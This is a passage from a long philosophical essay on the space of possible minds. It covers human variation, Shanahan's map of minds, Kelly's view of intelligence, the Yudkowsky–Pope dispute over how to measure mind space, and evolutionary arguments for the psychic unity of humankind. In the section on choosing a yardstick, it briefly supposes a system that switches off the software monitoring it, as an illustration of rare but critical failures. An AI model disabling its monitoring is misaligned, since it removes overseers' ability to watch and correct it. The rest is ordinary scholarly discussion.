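Human variation shows that possible minds can differ at least as much as people do, however human minds came to be the ones we know about. A botanist who has seen only one garden, whose owner grows nothing but blue flowers, still knows that plants can differ as much as those plants do. She would go wrong only if she concluded that most flowers are blue. Human variation also sets no upper limit on how much minds can differ. We would observe the same people whether there were no possible minds beyond the human range or minds a million times farther apart than any two people.

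The minimum can rise but never fall. If octopuses have minds, and an octopus's mind differs from a person's more than any two people's minds differ from each other, the minimum rises to that larger difference.

An argument that extends beyond known minds needs a further premise. Yampolskiy, for instance, arrives at infinitely many possible minds by treating minds as software. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober instead assume that we are typical. According to Nautilus' *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness*, their principle is that Earthlings are more likely to be mediocre than exceptional, which suggests that flesh-and-blood creatures from Earth are not the only conscious beings. Someone who rejects that principle can still accept that human variation shows the minimum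 range of possible minds.

### Recombining human traits

Human variation might still hint at more than a minimum. If traits vary separately in people, perhaps a mind could combine them as no person does. Suppose people differed in a hundred independent ways, each with two equally common options. There would be about 10^30 combinations, and the chance that even one pair among 8 billion people were opposites in all hundred ways would be about one in 40 billion. Such a pair would still be possible, so the range of possible minds would be wider than the range among living people.

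The calculation depends on the traits being independent. If all hundred were always present or absent together, there would be only two kinds of person and nothing to recombine. A dependence can also be hidden and prevent abilities from being combined. Feynman could read while counting because he counted verbally, and Tukey could talk while counting because he counted visually. A mind that could read, talk and count at once would need another way to count, and we can't tell from a list of the two men's abilities whether there is one.

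It is even harder to judge whether traits that normally come together can exist apart. In his 2018 talk, Shanahan suggests that aspects of consciousness that tend to occur together in humans could occur separately in an AI. He imagines a system that is aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer. Brain injuries separate some abilities that healthy people have together, but that doesn't mean every such separation is possible.

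Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about how much of human consciousness a being could lack and still be conscious. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) notes that the philosopher David Chalmers defends the possibility of "pure thinkers", conscious beings that think but have never been able to sense anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds that all our experiences stem from our nature as living machines that care about their own persistence. If this is true of every conscious being, no designer could build one that has no concern for staying alive. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* says that nobody can yet settle whether AI could be conscious, because researchers don't agree on what would be enough to make a system conscious.

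### Extrapolating from human differences

A trait that varies by degree in people might go further in another kind of mind. Some people remember places better than others do, so we might guess that a mind could remember them far better than any person. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, says that squirrels already do, since a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. The guess is correct if his figure is right, but he gives no source for the figure.

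Other trends reach a limit. Someone could surely count silently faster than Feynman did, but at some speed the inner words would run together. A mind that counted a thousand numbers per second would need a method other than talking to itself, which is how Feynman counted. Extrapolation works only as far as the mechanism behind the human differences can go, and measurements of people don't show where that limit is.

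Kelly argues that every dimension of intelligence has a limit, because physical quantities such as temperature and speed do. He asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. The analogy with physics doesn't show where the limits are, and his own examples count against the suggestion that humans have reached them, since he thinks squirrels are better than humans at one kind of memory and calculators are better at arithmetic.

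Some minds may be out of reach of both methods. Kelly points out that the inventors of aircraft took their inspiration from flapping wings but built a propeller on a fixed wing, a way of flying unknown in biology. Combining the wings of different birds or imagining larger ones would not have led to this design. Kelly expects people to invent new ways of thinking too. Shanahan (2011) suggests that a certain philosophical insight is perhaps the only meaningful idea we can form of a mind beyond the limits of human cognitive architecture.

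### Shanahan's map of minds

In his 2016 essay "Conscious exotica", Shanahan mapped minds by two properties, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. His 2025 paper on disembodied minds includes a version of the map. A brick is in the bottom left corner, low on both properties. The region for beings that are highly conscious but hardly human-like is empty, and he calls it the "void of inscrutability".

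The void in Shanahan's map limits what we can call conscious, not how varied complex systems can be. He bases it on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that words for experience get their meaning from what people can observe in a shared world, not on a survey of minds. Suppose we met something whose behaviour was as complex as a whole society's and completely unintelligible to us. Shanahan thinks our concept of consciousness doesn't apply to such a thing, so he would not say it might be conscious in some way we could never detect. He would put it down near the brick, though he adds that if the map had a third axis for complexity, the thing might be a long way from the brick. He also describes the map as philosophically problematic and its purpose as "purely rhetorical".

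Shanahan thinks we can find out whether talk of consciousness suits some exotic being only if we can "engineer an encounter" with it. For an octopus, this means putting on scuba gear and spending time with it. Such encounters, together with science, have helped to change attitudes. The UK Parliament recognised octopuses as sentient in 2022, after a review concluded with high confidence that they met seven of its eight criteria.

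A harder case is an imaginary white cube from the Moon with no visible behaviour. Scientists work out that the heat patterns inside it are a computation that simulates a world with an agent in it. Engineers then put an object into that world and use it to meet the agent. Shanahan admits the story is fanciful, and he expects any extraterrestrials to differ from humans far more than octopuses do.

Language models are hard to place on the map. Shanahan finds their use of language very human-like, but considers them otherwise more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, all of which have bodies and share our biological heritage. He puts them at the edge of the void. In 2024 he had argued that a chatbot that only exchanges text is not even a candidate for consciousness, because we can't be with it in a shared world. He thought a robot body or a virtual one could make it a candidate.

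In the 2025 paper, Shanahan asks how we might describe the experience of such a system if we came to call it conscious. He adapts an image from the psychologist William James, who denied that human experience is like a string of separate beads. If it were, Shanahan writes, each bead would closely resemble the one before, like pearls, because animals move through a world that mostly changes gradually. A language model takes in tokens that don't resemble their neighbours, so its string would have beads of random colours.

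The word "I" is also less settled for a language model than for a person. If a chatbot writes "our interaction will help me to improve", "me" has to refer to something beyond the conversation, since any improvement would come from later training. If it denies having said something it wrote in another window, "I" can refer only to the current conversation. Shanahan sees no need to choose between these uses, and he offers his descriptions as poetic rather than literal truth. But the number of separate conversations a system can hold at once is a literal fact, and if we measured only that, ordinary human differences would set a minimum of about zero for the range of possible minds.

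### Kelly's many dimensions

Kelly objects to drawing intelligence as a single line with small animals at one end and geniuses at the other. He says nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus in the right order. He thinks intelligence is a combination of many kinds of thinking, each of which varies by degree, much as the instruments in a symphony differ in pitch and tempo as well as loudness. A squirrel's memory for acorns, for example, comes with other abilities that are weak compared with ours.

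From this Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, but that doesn't follow. With many dimensions, some pairs of minds can't be ranked, because each is better at something. But a mind that matched or beat us on every dimension, and beat us on at least one, would be smarter however we weighted them. Kelly rules out such a mind by appealing to trade-offs. He argues that nothing can be the best at everything, so a general machine will lose to specialised ones. But a machine can lose to specialised machines in every field and still beat a person in all of them, especially if it has far more computing power. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also finds his case against superhuman AI unconvincing. His remarks on how fast AI was improving are long out of date, but his view that intelligence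 has many dimensions doesn't depend on them.

Kelly also thinks human intelligence is "stuck in the corner somewhere" of the space of possible intelligences. *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (Kelly, 2015) had already described it as filling only a small corner. To know that the corner is small, he would need some idea of how far the space extends, and he concedes in his 2017 essay that we haven't invented enough kinds of mind to see the full space. If so, he can say that other kinds of mind are possible, but not how small a part of the space human intelligence fills.

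Kelly is much closer to the small-cluster view and does not hold the minimum-only view. Shanahan supplies material for the minimum-only view but does not defend it. Closer To Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights from Disembodied Minds* describes his project as an attempt to learn which conceptions of minds are intelligible to embodied, social creatures like us. He expects an "extraordinary menagerie" of AI because of how the systems work and what companies might make with them, not because of how much people differ. Sloman comes close to the basic inference when he writes, in a passage Ball quotes, that there is clearly more than one sort of mind, but he doesn't stop at a minimum either.

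### Too weak, or too human?

Someone who has to decide how to test or regulate an AI system may find a bare minimum useless. It gives no probability that the next system will be deceptive, or curious, or anything else, and it would be equally true if all future AI systems were nearly identical. (It concerns the variety that is possible, and a company could run a million copies of one model.)

This describes the minimum fairly, but it isn't a reason to read more into human differences. If those differences don't contain the information the regulator needs, the regulator has to get it from the system and its training. The minimum does have one practical use, which is to refute claims about what every mind must do. Feynman might have concluded from his own case that nobody can count and talk at the same time. One breakfast with Tukey, who could do both, was enough to show that he would have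 been wrong, however typical Tukey was.

The opposite complaint is that starting from people makes us the standard for all other minds. A talk synopsis from AISB (2026), a British society for AI research, recommends mapping the properties of mind without giving priority to human minds. It warns that we otherwise risk both anthropomorphising AI and treating human thought as a mere algorithm. Shanahan's map is open to this complaint because one of its axes is likeness to us.

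The inference uses humans only as examples. An octopus would serve just as well, because any two minds show that the range is at least as wide as the difference between them. The complaint does apply to the choice of scale. Psychologists have built most of their scales around ways people differ, so a minimum on those scales may leave out the differences that matter most between a person and a machine. Adding scales would fix this, and the inference works on each of them.

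Kelly's essay challenges the use of human examples for AI more directly. He accepts that any universal computer could reproduce human thinking if it had unlimited time and memory, but real machines have neither. He concludes that only something very like living brain tissue could produce a very human-like thought process. If he is right, the minimum still holds for possible minds in general but may not apply to minds that run on silicon chips. However, his premise shows only that a simulation might be slow or expensive, which would not make such a mind impossible.

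## How the distance between two minds is measured

A region of mind space has a size only once someone decides which differences between minds count and how much each one counts. That decision affects both the small-cluster view that the human region is tiny and Pope's claim that the set of minds people could soon build is surprisingly small.

Feynman and Tukey both counted to 60 on time, so they look nearly identical if we compare only their timing, but like opposites once we include what else they could do while counting.

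If we measure similarity by counting all the properties two minds share, every pair of minds is equally similar. Take Feynman, Tukey and a chatbot. We can form eight groups from these three, including the empty group and the group of all three. Treat membership of each group as a property. Feynman and Tukey share two properties, because they both belong to the group of just those two and to the group of all three. Feynman and the chatbot also share two, for the same reason. With more minds, each pair shares more properties, but the number is still the same for every pair. Mathematicians call this the ugly duckling theorem, because it makes an ugly duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. To make some pairs more similar than others, we have to give some properties more weight, for instance by caring more about having a brain than about being either Tukey or a chatbot.

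Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who has studied the inner workings of neural networks at the research group EleutherAI, asked people in an online comment to stop calling mind space enormously broad. She added: "How have you established a measure on mind-space that isn't totally arbitrary?" A measure assigns sizes to regions, so we need one to say that humans fill a small share of the space. To say that two people are alike, we need a distance, which assigns a number to each pair of minds.

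The result of spreading possible minds evenly over the space depends on the scale, so the method isn't neutral. Suppose minds could count silently at any speed from one number per second to a billion, and people counted between one and ten per second. If we spread minds evenly over speeds, people cover less than a hundred-millionth of the range, but they cover a ninth of it if we spread minds evenly over powers of ten. Both scales are reasonable ways to record speed.

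*What shape has mindspace*, a forum post that describes itself as babbling, concedes that people call mindspace a space before they have defined what kind of space it is. A commenter there proposed building a topology of mindspace from a theory of consciousness, and called the idea speculation. A topology describes how the parts of a space are connected, and stretching the space doesn't change it. It might therefore show whether mindspace has the gaps that Sloman expected, but not that the human region is small.

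Belrose's objection applies to Pope's small surface as well as to Yudkowsky's dot. It also affects her own suggestion that systems trained on similar data might converge on similar concepts and values, as separate species sometimes evolve similar features. Researchers can test this only if they can tell how similar two concepts are.

### Three dimensions out of forty

In the podcast that Pope criticised, Yudkowsky compared people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine, painted slightly different colours. Matthew Gray, who comments online as Vaniver, replied under Pope's post. He agreed with Pope that realistic minds lie on thin surfaces, but he didn't think this contradicted Yudkowsky. A colour takes three numbers to describe, so cars that differ only in colour vary in three dimensions. Gray thought Yudkowsky's picture would be basically right if mind space had 40 intrinsic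 dimensions and humans varied on only 3 of them. He granted that it would be comically wrong if it meant that humans vary on 3 of 40 million dimensions, but he doubted that Yudkowsky meant this.

Pope replied by repeating his claim that data shape a mind more than its design does. Networks trained on human-like data already behaved in quite human-like ways, so he thought developers could get very close to human minds on the dimensions that matter for values and behaviour without copying every quirk of the brain.

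This reply concerns how near a trained system can get to people, which is a separate question from how much people differ, so it doesn't dispute the 3 out of 40. As wedrifid argued, a region's share of mind space is no guide to how likely developers are to reach it. *Counting Arguments and AI* gives the example of autocorrect, which doesn't check every possible correction at each keystroke because there are far too many. The number of possible corrections is no reason to expect a phone to suggest gibberish.

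When Pope says that some dimensions matter, he also gives them more weight than others. Suppose one of Gray's 37 fixed dimensions is the number of conversations a mind can hold at once. A language model might match people in its values but be far from them on that dimension. Whether it counts as close to people then depends on how much weight each dimension gets.

### Volume and distance

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on such choices. Suppose 40 traits, each on a scale from 0 to 1, describe every possible mind, and possible minds are spread evenly over all the combinations. People cover the full range on 3 traits but only a tenth of the range on each of the other 37, and they are spread evenly within that region.

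The human share of the volume is one tenth multiplied by itself 37 times, or 10^-37. If someone picked a trillion possible minds at random every second for the age of the universe, they would almost certainly never pick one from the human region.

The distance between two minds is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on each trait. The squared difference between two random numbers from a range of length L averages L²/6. For two random minds, the sum over all 40 traits averages 40/6, and its square root is about 2.58. For two people, the 3 variable traits contribute 3/6 and the other 37 contribute 0.37/6, and the square root of the sum is about 0.75. By this root-mean-square distance, two people are 29% as far apart as two random minds, so human minds are spread too widely to be called a dot.

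Stretching the scale of the 3 variable traits tenfold makes differences on them count for more. This changes the distances between minds a great deal, but the human share of the volume stays the same because the human region and the whole space stretch together.

| Scale of the 3 variable traits | Human share of the volume | Distance between two people, compared with two random minds |
|---|---|---|
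| Same as the other 37 | 10^-37 | 29% |
| Stretched tenfold | 10^-37 | 94% |
| Shrunk tenfold | 10^-37 | 10% |

The choice of weights can bring the last figure arbitrarily close to 100% but never below 10%, because people cover at least a tenth of the range on every trait. So Yudkowsky and Pope could agree about every mind in the example and still disagree about whether people are nearly identical.

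Volume is a poor guide to variety when there are many traits, because it multiplies together the share of the range that people cover on each one. If people covered 90% of the range on each of 40 traits, they would fill only about 1.5% of the volume. They would fill none of it if they were completely fixed on one trait, even if they covered the whole range on the other 39. Gray's humans have zero volume because they are fixed on 37 dimensions.

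For questions about AI, the distance from a person to some other mind may matter more than the distance between two people. If the human tenth lies in the middle of each of the 37 scales, a random mind is about 2.5 times as far from a person as another person is. After the tenfold stretch, a random mind is only about 3% farther away than another person.

### Four candidate yardsticks

Real minds don't come with 40 traits already scaled, so we need another way to measure the distance between them. One candidate is the length of specification, the length of the shortest program that would turn a complete description of one mind into a complete description of the other. If the descriptions cover only what a mind starts with, the measure favours the small-cluster view, because people grow from largely the same genes and the code for a neural network looks nothing like a genome. If they cover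 the finished mind, most of their length comes from what the mind has learned, and the measure favours the near-human view. Two people with very different lives may then be far apart, while a model trained on human text shares a good deal of material with both.

The length of a specification doesn't reflect the importance of what it specifies. A memorised telephone number can take more bits than the difference between wanting something and wanting to prevent it. *What shape has mindspace* similarly argues that alignment, meaning how well a mind's aims fit ours, depends on a mind's goals but doesn't vary smoothly with them, so two minds with almost the same goals can differ greatly in how safe they are. The length of a specification also depends on the programming language. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, but that length could exceed the differences we are trying to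 measure.

The trillion-bit argument gives every specification of a given length the same weight. Belrose rejects a similar step in arguments that treat an AI's goals as drawn uniformly at random. She points out that neural networks are biased towards simple functions, which roughly means that their outputs tend to change gradually as the inputs change. One could instead measure a region of mind space by the share of training runs that end there. This is less arbitrary than counting specifications, but it measures which minds are likely rather than which are conceivable.

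A mind's behaviour is easier to observe than its complete specification, so we can compare two minds by putting them in the same situations and recording how often they act differently. Belrose prefers this kind of evidence to theories about what an AI wants deep down. On her account, a system has internalised a goal if it keeps pursuing it in new situations, which researchers can at least partly test. Models' behaviour in ordinary conversation supports the view that they are near-human, because pretraining pushes a model to continue text as people would. But the choice of situations can reverse the result. If the test is to hold a thousand conversations at once, every person fails, so people look identical to each other and different from a model that succeeds.

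Comparing internal representations can reveal differences that behaviour hides. It would have shown that Feynman and Tukey counted differently before anyone asked either man to talk while counting. But researchers still have to decide which differences to ignore. For example, the networks that Moschella and colleagues trained on the same images are far apart when compared by their raw codes, but close when compared by the angles between those codes.

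The distance between human and AI minds also depends on what is compared. Comparing physical mechanisms favours the small-cluster view, because all human brains follow the same plan and no language model follows it. We could instead compare which things each mind treats as alike, regardless of mechanism. That would favour the near-human view if networks trained on human data group things much as people do.

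We might also call two minds close if one can be used to predict the other well. People often predict a stranger's reaction correctly by imagining their own. Yudkowsky complains that they also do this with AIs, where it fails. Such failures favour the small-cluster view, but language models learn to predict what people write, which favours the near-human view.

Unlike an ordinary distance, the distance between two minds need not be the same in both directions. Predicting something also doesn't require resembling it, since a weather program can predict a storm without being like one. A model's skill at predicting people is better evidence that it resembles them if the skill comes from treating them as similar to itself than from having studied them separately.

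None of the four favours the minimum-only view in particular, though the size of the minimum varies with the yardstick.

### Choosing a yardstick for a purpose

A driver measures the distance between two towns along the roads, and a pilot measures it in a straight line, because each measure suits what that person wants to do. A purpose can also justify a way of measuring the distance between minds. If we want to know whether our experience of people will help us predict what an AI system does, then a difference between people and the system matters to the extent that it makes our predictions worse.

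Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Pope is about how well human nature can guide predictions about AIs. Researchers can test whether it is as poor a guide as Yudkowsky thinks by having people predict what a system will do in new situations. They don't need to work out the volume of mind space first.

"Prediction" is still too vague to set the weights. Suppose a person's guesses about a system are right 999 times in 1,000, and the other time the system switches off the software that monitors it. Someone choosing a writing assistant might reasonably call the system close to human, but an engineer deciding whether it should run a power station would care mostly about the one exception. An average distance, like the one in the 40-trait example, gives that exception very little weight.

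People can also choose the purpose that gives the answer they want. They can guard against this by specifying the situations and how much each kind of error matters before they look at the results.

Someone might still want to know how varied minds are, apart from any practical use. Some philosophers think certain properties mark real divisions in the world whatever our purposes, and that sorting animals by species is therefore better than sorting them by the date they were first photographed. If there are such divisions among minds, they could provide the measure Belrose asks for. Biologists can defend their groupings of animals by appealing to ancestry, but a language model and a person have no common ancestor that would settle how to group them.

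## How much human minds share because of common descent

Any two people, unlike a person and a language model, have a common ancestor, and this is the main biological reason to expect human minds to be alike. The idea that all human groups share the same basic mental make-up, which anthropologists call psychic unity, is older than genetics.

The nineteenth-century German anthropologist Adolf Bastian held that humankind is a single species and that cultures differ for social rather than biological reasons, according to AnthroBase's *Bastian, Adolf (1826–1905)*. Anyone who accepted this had to give up the idea that people with unfamiliar customs were born with a different kind of mind.

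Bastian thought that all people share a fairly small number of elementary ideas, which physical surroundings and historical events shape into the folk ideas of each people. The encyclopedia article *Bastian, Adolf* reports that he compared an elementary idea to a chemist's element or a botanist's cell. Nobody could observe an elementary idea directly. *Can Humanity be Mapped?* describes how he had to abstract these ideas from an enormous body of data on how different peoples think.

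Edward Tylor brought psychic unity into British anthropology, where many scholars believed, in the words of Lancaster University's *Psychic unity of mankind*, that all cultures were "destined to move through the same 'stages'". A Victorian could therefore believe that a villager in Borneo had the same kind of mind as a Londoner and still rank the villager's culture far behind. Franz Boas, who learned the thesis from Bastian and taught it to a generation of American anthropologists, agreed that all humans have the same kind of mind but rejected the idea that all cultures move through the same stages.

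A later anthropologist, Donald Brown, compiled a list of human universals, traits found in every known society. They include telling stories, joking, making promises, keeping secrets and feeling sexual jealousy. The list is good evidence that societies have a lot in common, but weaker evidence about individual brains. Every society may have marriage although many people never marry. Societies can also resemble each other because they copied each other or faced the same problems, even if brains have no special wiring for the trait. Exceptions can also go unnoticed. One reader of Yudkowsky's work pointed out that perhaps 2% of people are "face blind" but have learned to get by and rarely mention it.

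### Why sex keeps complex machinery the same

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued for psychic unity on genetic grounds in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They wanted to explain how there could be one human nature when almost every person has a unique set of genes.

The argument starts from complex adaptations, which are evolved traits that need many genes working together, such as the eye. A woman's reproductive system, for example, takes thousands of genes to build, and its parts have to fit each other like the parts of an engine. You can change the colour of a radiator hose without affecting the car, and you can make one part slightly better or worse, but a radically different part will stop the engine unless you redesign others to match. Random mutation can make small changes to single parts, but it almost never produces a new set of matching parts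 all at once.

Sexual reproduction makes this harder, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. If only women had the genes for building female organs and only men had the genes for male organs, their children would inherit some of each and end up with neither system complete. Instead, both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both systems, and a gene on the Y chromosome, SRY, switches between them. (Tooby and Cosmides name the wrong gene. Biologists identified SRY later in 1990.) In alligators, the temperature of the egg acts as the switch.

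Tooby and Cosmides conclude that the genes for any complex adaptation must be present in nearly everyone, and they see no reason to exempt the mind. They support including the mind by citing the AI research of their day, which had shown that a program needed elaborate procedures even to move half a dozen blocks around. But programmers wrote those procedures by hand, and today's networks learn theirs from data. So the complexity of a mental ability doesn't show that the ability is innate, though the mechanism that learns it may be.

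If the machinery is universal, inherited differences between people must be mostly differences of degree. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that everyone has the same mechanism for aggression but that genes set its trigger point higher in some people than in others, just as some people have larger or more acidic stomachs. They compare the total effect of inherited differences to giving identical brains 10,000 microscopic injuries each, in random places, plus a few larger ones.

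A trait can be inherited without being heritable, because heritability is the share of the differences in a population that comes from genetic differences. Our genes specify that we have two legs, but almost everyone is born with two, so the heritability of leg number is about zero. By the same reasoning, the twin studies that Patel put to Deutsch can't show that people have different mental designs. Even if genes caused all the differences in IQ, those could be differences in how well the same design works.

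People vary a lot genetically, and Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of this variation to parasites, which adapt to the proteins of their hosts. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that have eaten through the wooden house can't move on to the brick one, but the rooms are identical in all three.

### Innate and manifest psychology

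Tooby and Cosmides call the shared machinery our innate psychology, and what people think, feel and do their manifest psychology. The same innate psychology can produce very different manifest psychologies under different conditions. A woman who has never had reason to suspect a partner may never have felt jealous, but on their account she has the same mechanism for jealousy as a woman whose husband has been having an affair for years. If the affair continues, the difference between the two women will too, and a psychologist could mistake it for an inherited difference in character.

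The distinction resembles Bastian's, but it has innate mechanisms where his has elementary ideas. Feynman's and Tukey's ways of counting belong to manifest psychology, so they are not counterexamples to psychic unity.

However, the distinction between innate and manifest psychology makes psychic unity a much weaker guide to how similar people's minds are. Upbringing can change manifest psychology only in ways that the innate machinery permits. Tooby and Cosmides note that diet can turn a female ant into a worker or a queen, but not into a dog. Yet workers and queens are very different, and we can't tell from the genetics how much two people's manifest minds could differ.

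### Six genes at ten per cent

Yudkowsky gives a numerical example of the genetic argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). He imagines an adaptation with six interdependent parts, each needing its own gene. If 10% of people have each gene, and the genes are independent, the chance that a person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

That is correct if 10% of *people* have each gene in working form. Geneticists more often give the frequency of a gene version among all copies in the population, and everyone has two copies of most genes. If 10% of copies are the useful version and a person needs only one, the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The chance of having all six genes in useful form is then 0.19⁶, about 1 in 21,000. If a person needs two useful copies of each gene, the chance is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. Among 8 billion people, about 8,000 would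 have the adaptation under the first assumption, about 380,000 under the second, and probably nobody under the third.

Yudkowsky's conclusion holds in all three versions, because selection depends on how often a gene helps its carriers. By his figures, a person with one of the genes has the other five only once in 100,000 cases, so the gene is almost never useful and doesn't tend to spread. If someone did have one copy of each of the six genes, a given child of theirs would inherit the full set only once in 64 times, unless the other parent supplied some of them.

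An adaptation that depends on more genes needs each of them to be much more common. The first column of this table gives the share of people who have each gene, and the other columns give the share who have the complete set.

| People with each gene | All of 6 genes | All of 100 genes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10^100 |
| 50% | 1 in 64 | about 1 in 10^30 |
| 90% | 53% | about 1 in 38,000 |
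| 99% | 94% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 90% |

Real organisms often cope with a missing or altered gene, so the table exaggerates how fragile adaptations are. It still shows why an ability that needs a hundred genes working together can't belong to a talented minority unless nearly everyone has nearly all of those genes. Yudkowsky infers that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot, and that there can be no X-Men, comic-book mutants with powers that other humans lack.

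### When a partner gene is still uncommon

Yudkowsky says adaptations develop one gene at a time, so an adaptation that needs six genes doesn't depend on six rare genes occurring together by chance in one individual. Gene A spreads first because it is useful alone, and gene B, which needs A, spreads afterwards. He adds that A has to become nearly universal before there is much selection for B. A commenter objected that B can spread when only 20% of the population has A, provided B does no harm without it.

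The commenter is right about two genes. If a fifth of people have gene A, and gene B gives a 5% advantage only to them, B's average advantage is 1%. In a large population, a steady 1% advantage is more than enough for selection to spread B. In the simplest model of selection, such a gene goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 900 generations. Throughout that time, some people would have both genes and others would not.

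But if B gives a 5% advantage only to carriers who also have five other genes, each found in 20% of the population, it helps just one carrier in 3,125, and its average advantage is less than 0.002%. Even when B depends only on A, B's spread makes A more useful, so both tend to become universal eventually. The objection therefore allows for adaptations that are still spreading, especially simple ones, but not for large and lasting differences in design.

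### When it pays to be rare

Natural selection can keep several versions of a gene in a population. If predators learn to look for the most common colour of prey, prey of rarer colours survive better, and several colours persist. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it can also preserve different ways of behaving.

The standard example is a contest over a prize worth V. "Hawks" fight for it and "doves" give way to hawks. Two doves each get half the prize on average, while two hawks fight and the loser is injured and loses C. Hawks do well when they are rare, because they mostly meet doves, but when they are common they mostly injure each other. If C is greater than V, the two types do equally well when hawks make up V/C of the population. If the prize is worth 2 and an injured hawk loses 10, that is 20%.

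*Human Cognitive Diversity* uses cases such as male sunfish, which come in three kinds, to criticise evolutionary psychologists for believing in a "monomorphic mind", a single best mental design. Critics raised similar examples in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay.

Tooby and Cosmides accept that hawks and doves can coexist, but they deny that the two could have separate sets of many genes, since interbreeding would scramble the sets. Everyone would need to have the machinery for both strategies, with a simple switch to select one. The switch could be a single gene, but they think it would more often be a person's circumstances, because someone committed to fighting from conception can't adapt to a place where fighting fails. They expect a real inherited type to show many traits that fit together, such as great strength and a readiness to fight, and they think a difference on one scale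 is more likely to be noise.

### The ruff's block of genes

The ruff, a wading bird, is a harder case because its males differ in many traits that vary together, and the cause is genetic. Males called Independents have dark, showy plumage and fight for a display ground. They make up 80% to 95% of males, according to *A comparison of the association between large haplotype blocks under selection*. Satellites have paler plumage and court females alongside an Independent. Faeders look like females and mate by stealth.

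McGrath (2023), in *Unmasking the Supergene Beneath the Ruff's Mating Strategies*, explains that these combinations hold together because a stretch of chromosome has flipped round. The flipped stretch doesn't normally exchange genes with the ordinary version, so parents pass it on as a block called a supergene. The block contains up to 125 genes, as *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion Associated With Three Male Mating Morphs* reports, and birds that inherit two flipped copies don't survive. *How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry* dates the Faeder version to 3.8 million years ago and the Satellite version to about half a million years ago.

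Selection seems to have kept the block without making it universal. *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* found that captive Faeder females had fewer surviving young than Independent females, and inferred that Faeder males probably make up for this by breeding unusually well.

The ruff is a counterexample to the claim that different designs within a species can never come from different sets of genes. Tooby and Cosmides nearly rule out such cases. In a footnote they allow that a few genes may stay together for a time, but they write that nobody had observed even 20 cooperating genes linked this way in humans, and that nobody should expect to.

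Ruffs may still support part of their account. *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs*, by Loveland, Zemella and colleagues, attributes much of the hormonal difference between the types to one gene in the block. The gene's enzyme converts testosterone into a weaker hormone, and works faster in Satellites and Faeders. So much of the difference between the types may come from something like a switch acting on machinery that all ruffs share, although the other genes in the block could matter too. Either way, a human type comparable to a Faeder would need a similar block, and people with it would probably be easy to recognise.

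### Small differences that add up

Minds can also vary more simply, through many genes that have small effects in the same direction. Recombination can't destroy this kind of variation, because each gene has its effect whichever others are present. Tooby and Cosmides mention the possibility in passing, and Yudkowsky allows that Einstein may have had a dozen such lucky genes, with each of his children losing half of them.

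They may underrate how much many small genetic effects could add up to. Suppose 10,000 genes each push a trait up or down by one unit, with even odds. Most people will score within 100 units of the average, and the most extreme of 8 billion people will be around 600 units from it. Someone whose genes all pushed the trait up would be 10,000 units above it. The trait would probably stop increasing long before that, but the limit would depend on how brains work, not on recombination. Breeders have used variation of this kind to turn wild foxes into friendly ones in about forty years.

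A difference of degree can also matter as much as a difference of design. One of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that everyone may have the machinery for pity, but people feel anything from none to a great deal of it, so we can't use psychic unity to predict how much a particular person will feel.

In *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending apply this reasoning to whole populations. They agree that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving Africa, but argue that simple changes have spread quickly, especially since farming began. The ability of many adults to digest milk is a well-established example. Cochran and Harpending think minds changed in the same way and that populations may now differ slightly in temperament and ability.

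Extending the argument from milk digestion to minds is speculative. A gene that is active in the brain could have recently become common for many reasons, and we can't tell from its spread what effect it has on thought. Tooby and Cosmides point out that about 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups. Groups could still differ on average in a particular trait, as dog breeds do even though about 70% of the variation among dogs is within breeds, but the 85% figure isn't evidence that they do. *Human Cognitive Diversity* notes that a difference between groups in one environment could shrink or reverse in another. Even if Cochran and Harpending were right, the differences would be small adjustments to shared machinery.

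### Do all people make the same faces?

Yudkowsky also offers evidence from psychology, writing that people in every known culture show joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same facial expressions. He calls this a "startling confirmation of evolutionary biology", because nothing obvious forces a happy animal to smile.

The psychologist Paul Ekman did the best-known research behind this claim. Around 1970, he and Wallace Friesen worked with the Fore people of New Guinea, many of whom had met few outsiders. They told each person a very short story, such as one about a man whose child has died, and asked which of a few photographed faces matched it. People usually chose the face Ekman expected, though they had trouble telling fear from surprise.

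In their 2019 review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues concluded that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but that they often express anger in other ways and also scowl when they are not angry. Experiments like Ekman's also make agreement more likely by having people choose from a short list of faces. People agree less when they have to describe a face in their own words.

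Ekman had always said that cultures teach people when to hide or exaggerate a feeling, so he could accept that faces often don't match emotions. That defence makes his theory harder to test, because it can explain both a smile and its absence. The genetic argument doesn't depend on whether Ekman is right, since shared machinery can produce different observable results. But Yudkowsky can't treat universal expressions as settled evidence for the genetic argument.

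### One kind of brain, many kinds of mind

Barrett (2021), in *Brains make more than one kind of mind*, goes further and denies that there is a single human nature. She accepts that humans have one brain architecture, but says each brain adjusts its fine wiring to its surroundings, and that different surroundings produce minds with different basic features. She writes that Westerners experience thinking and feeling as two things, while people raised in Balinese culture experience them as a blend. The expected response to fear in Bali is to fall asleep. The Himba of Namibia often make sense of each other from behaviour alone, without guessing at hidden thoughts.

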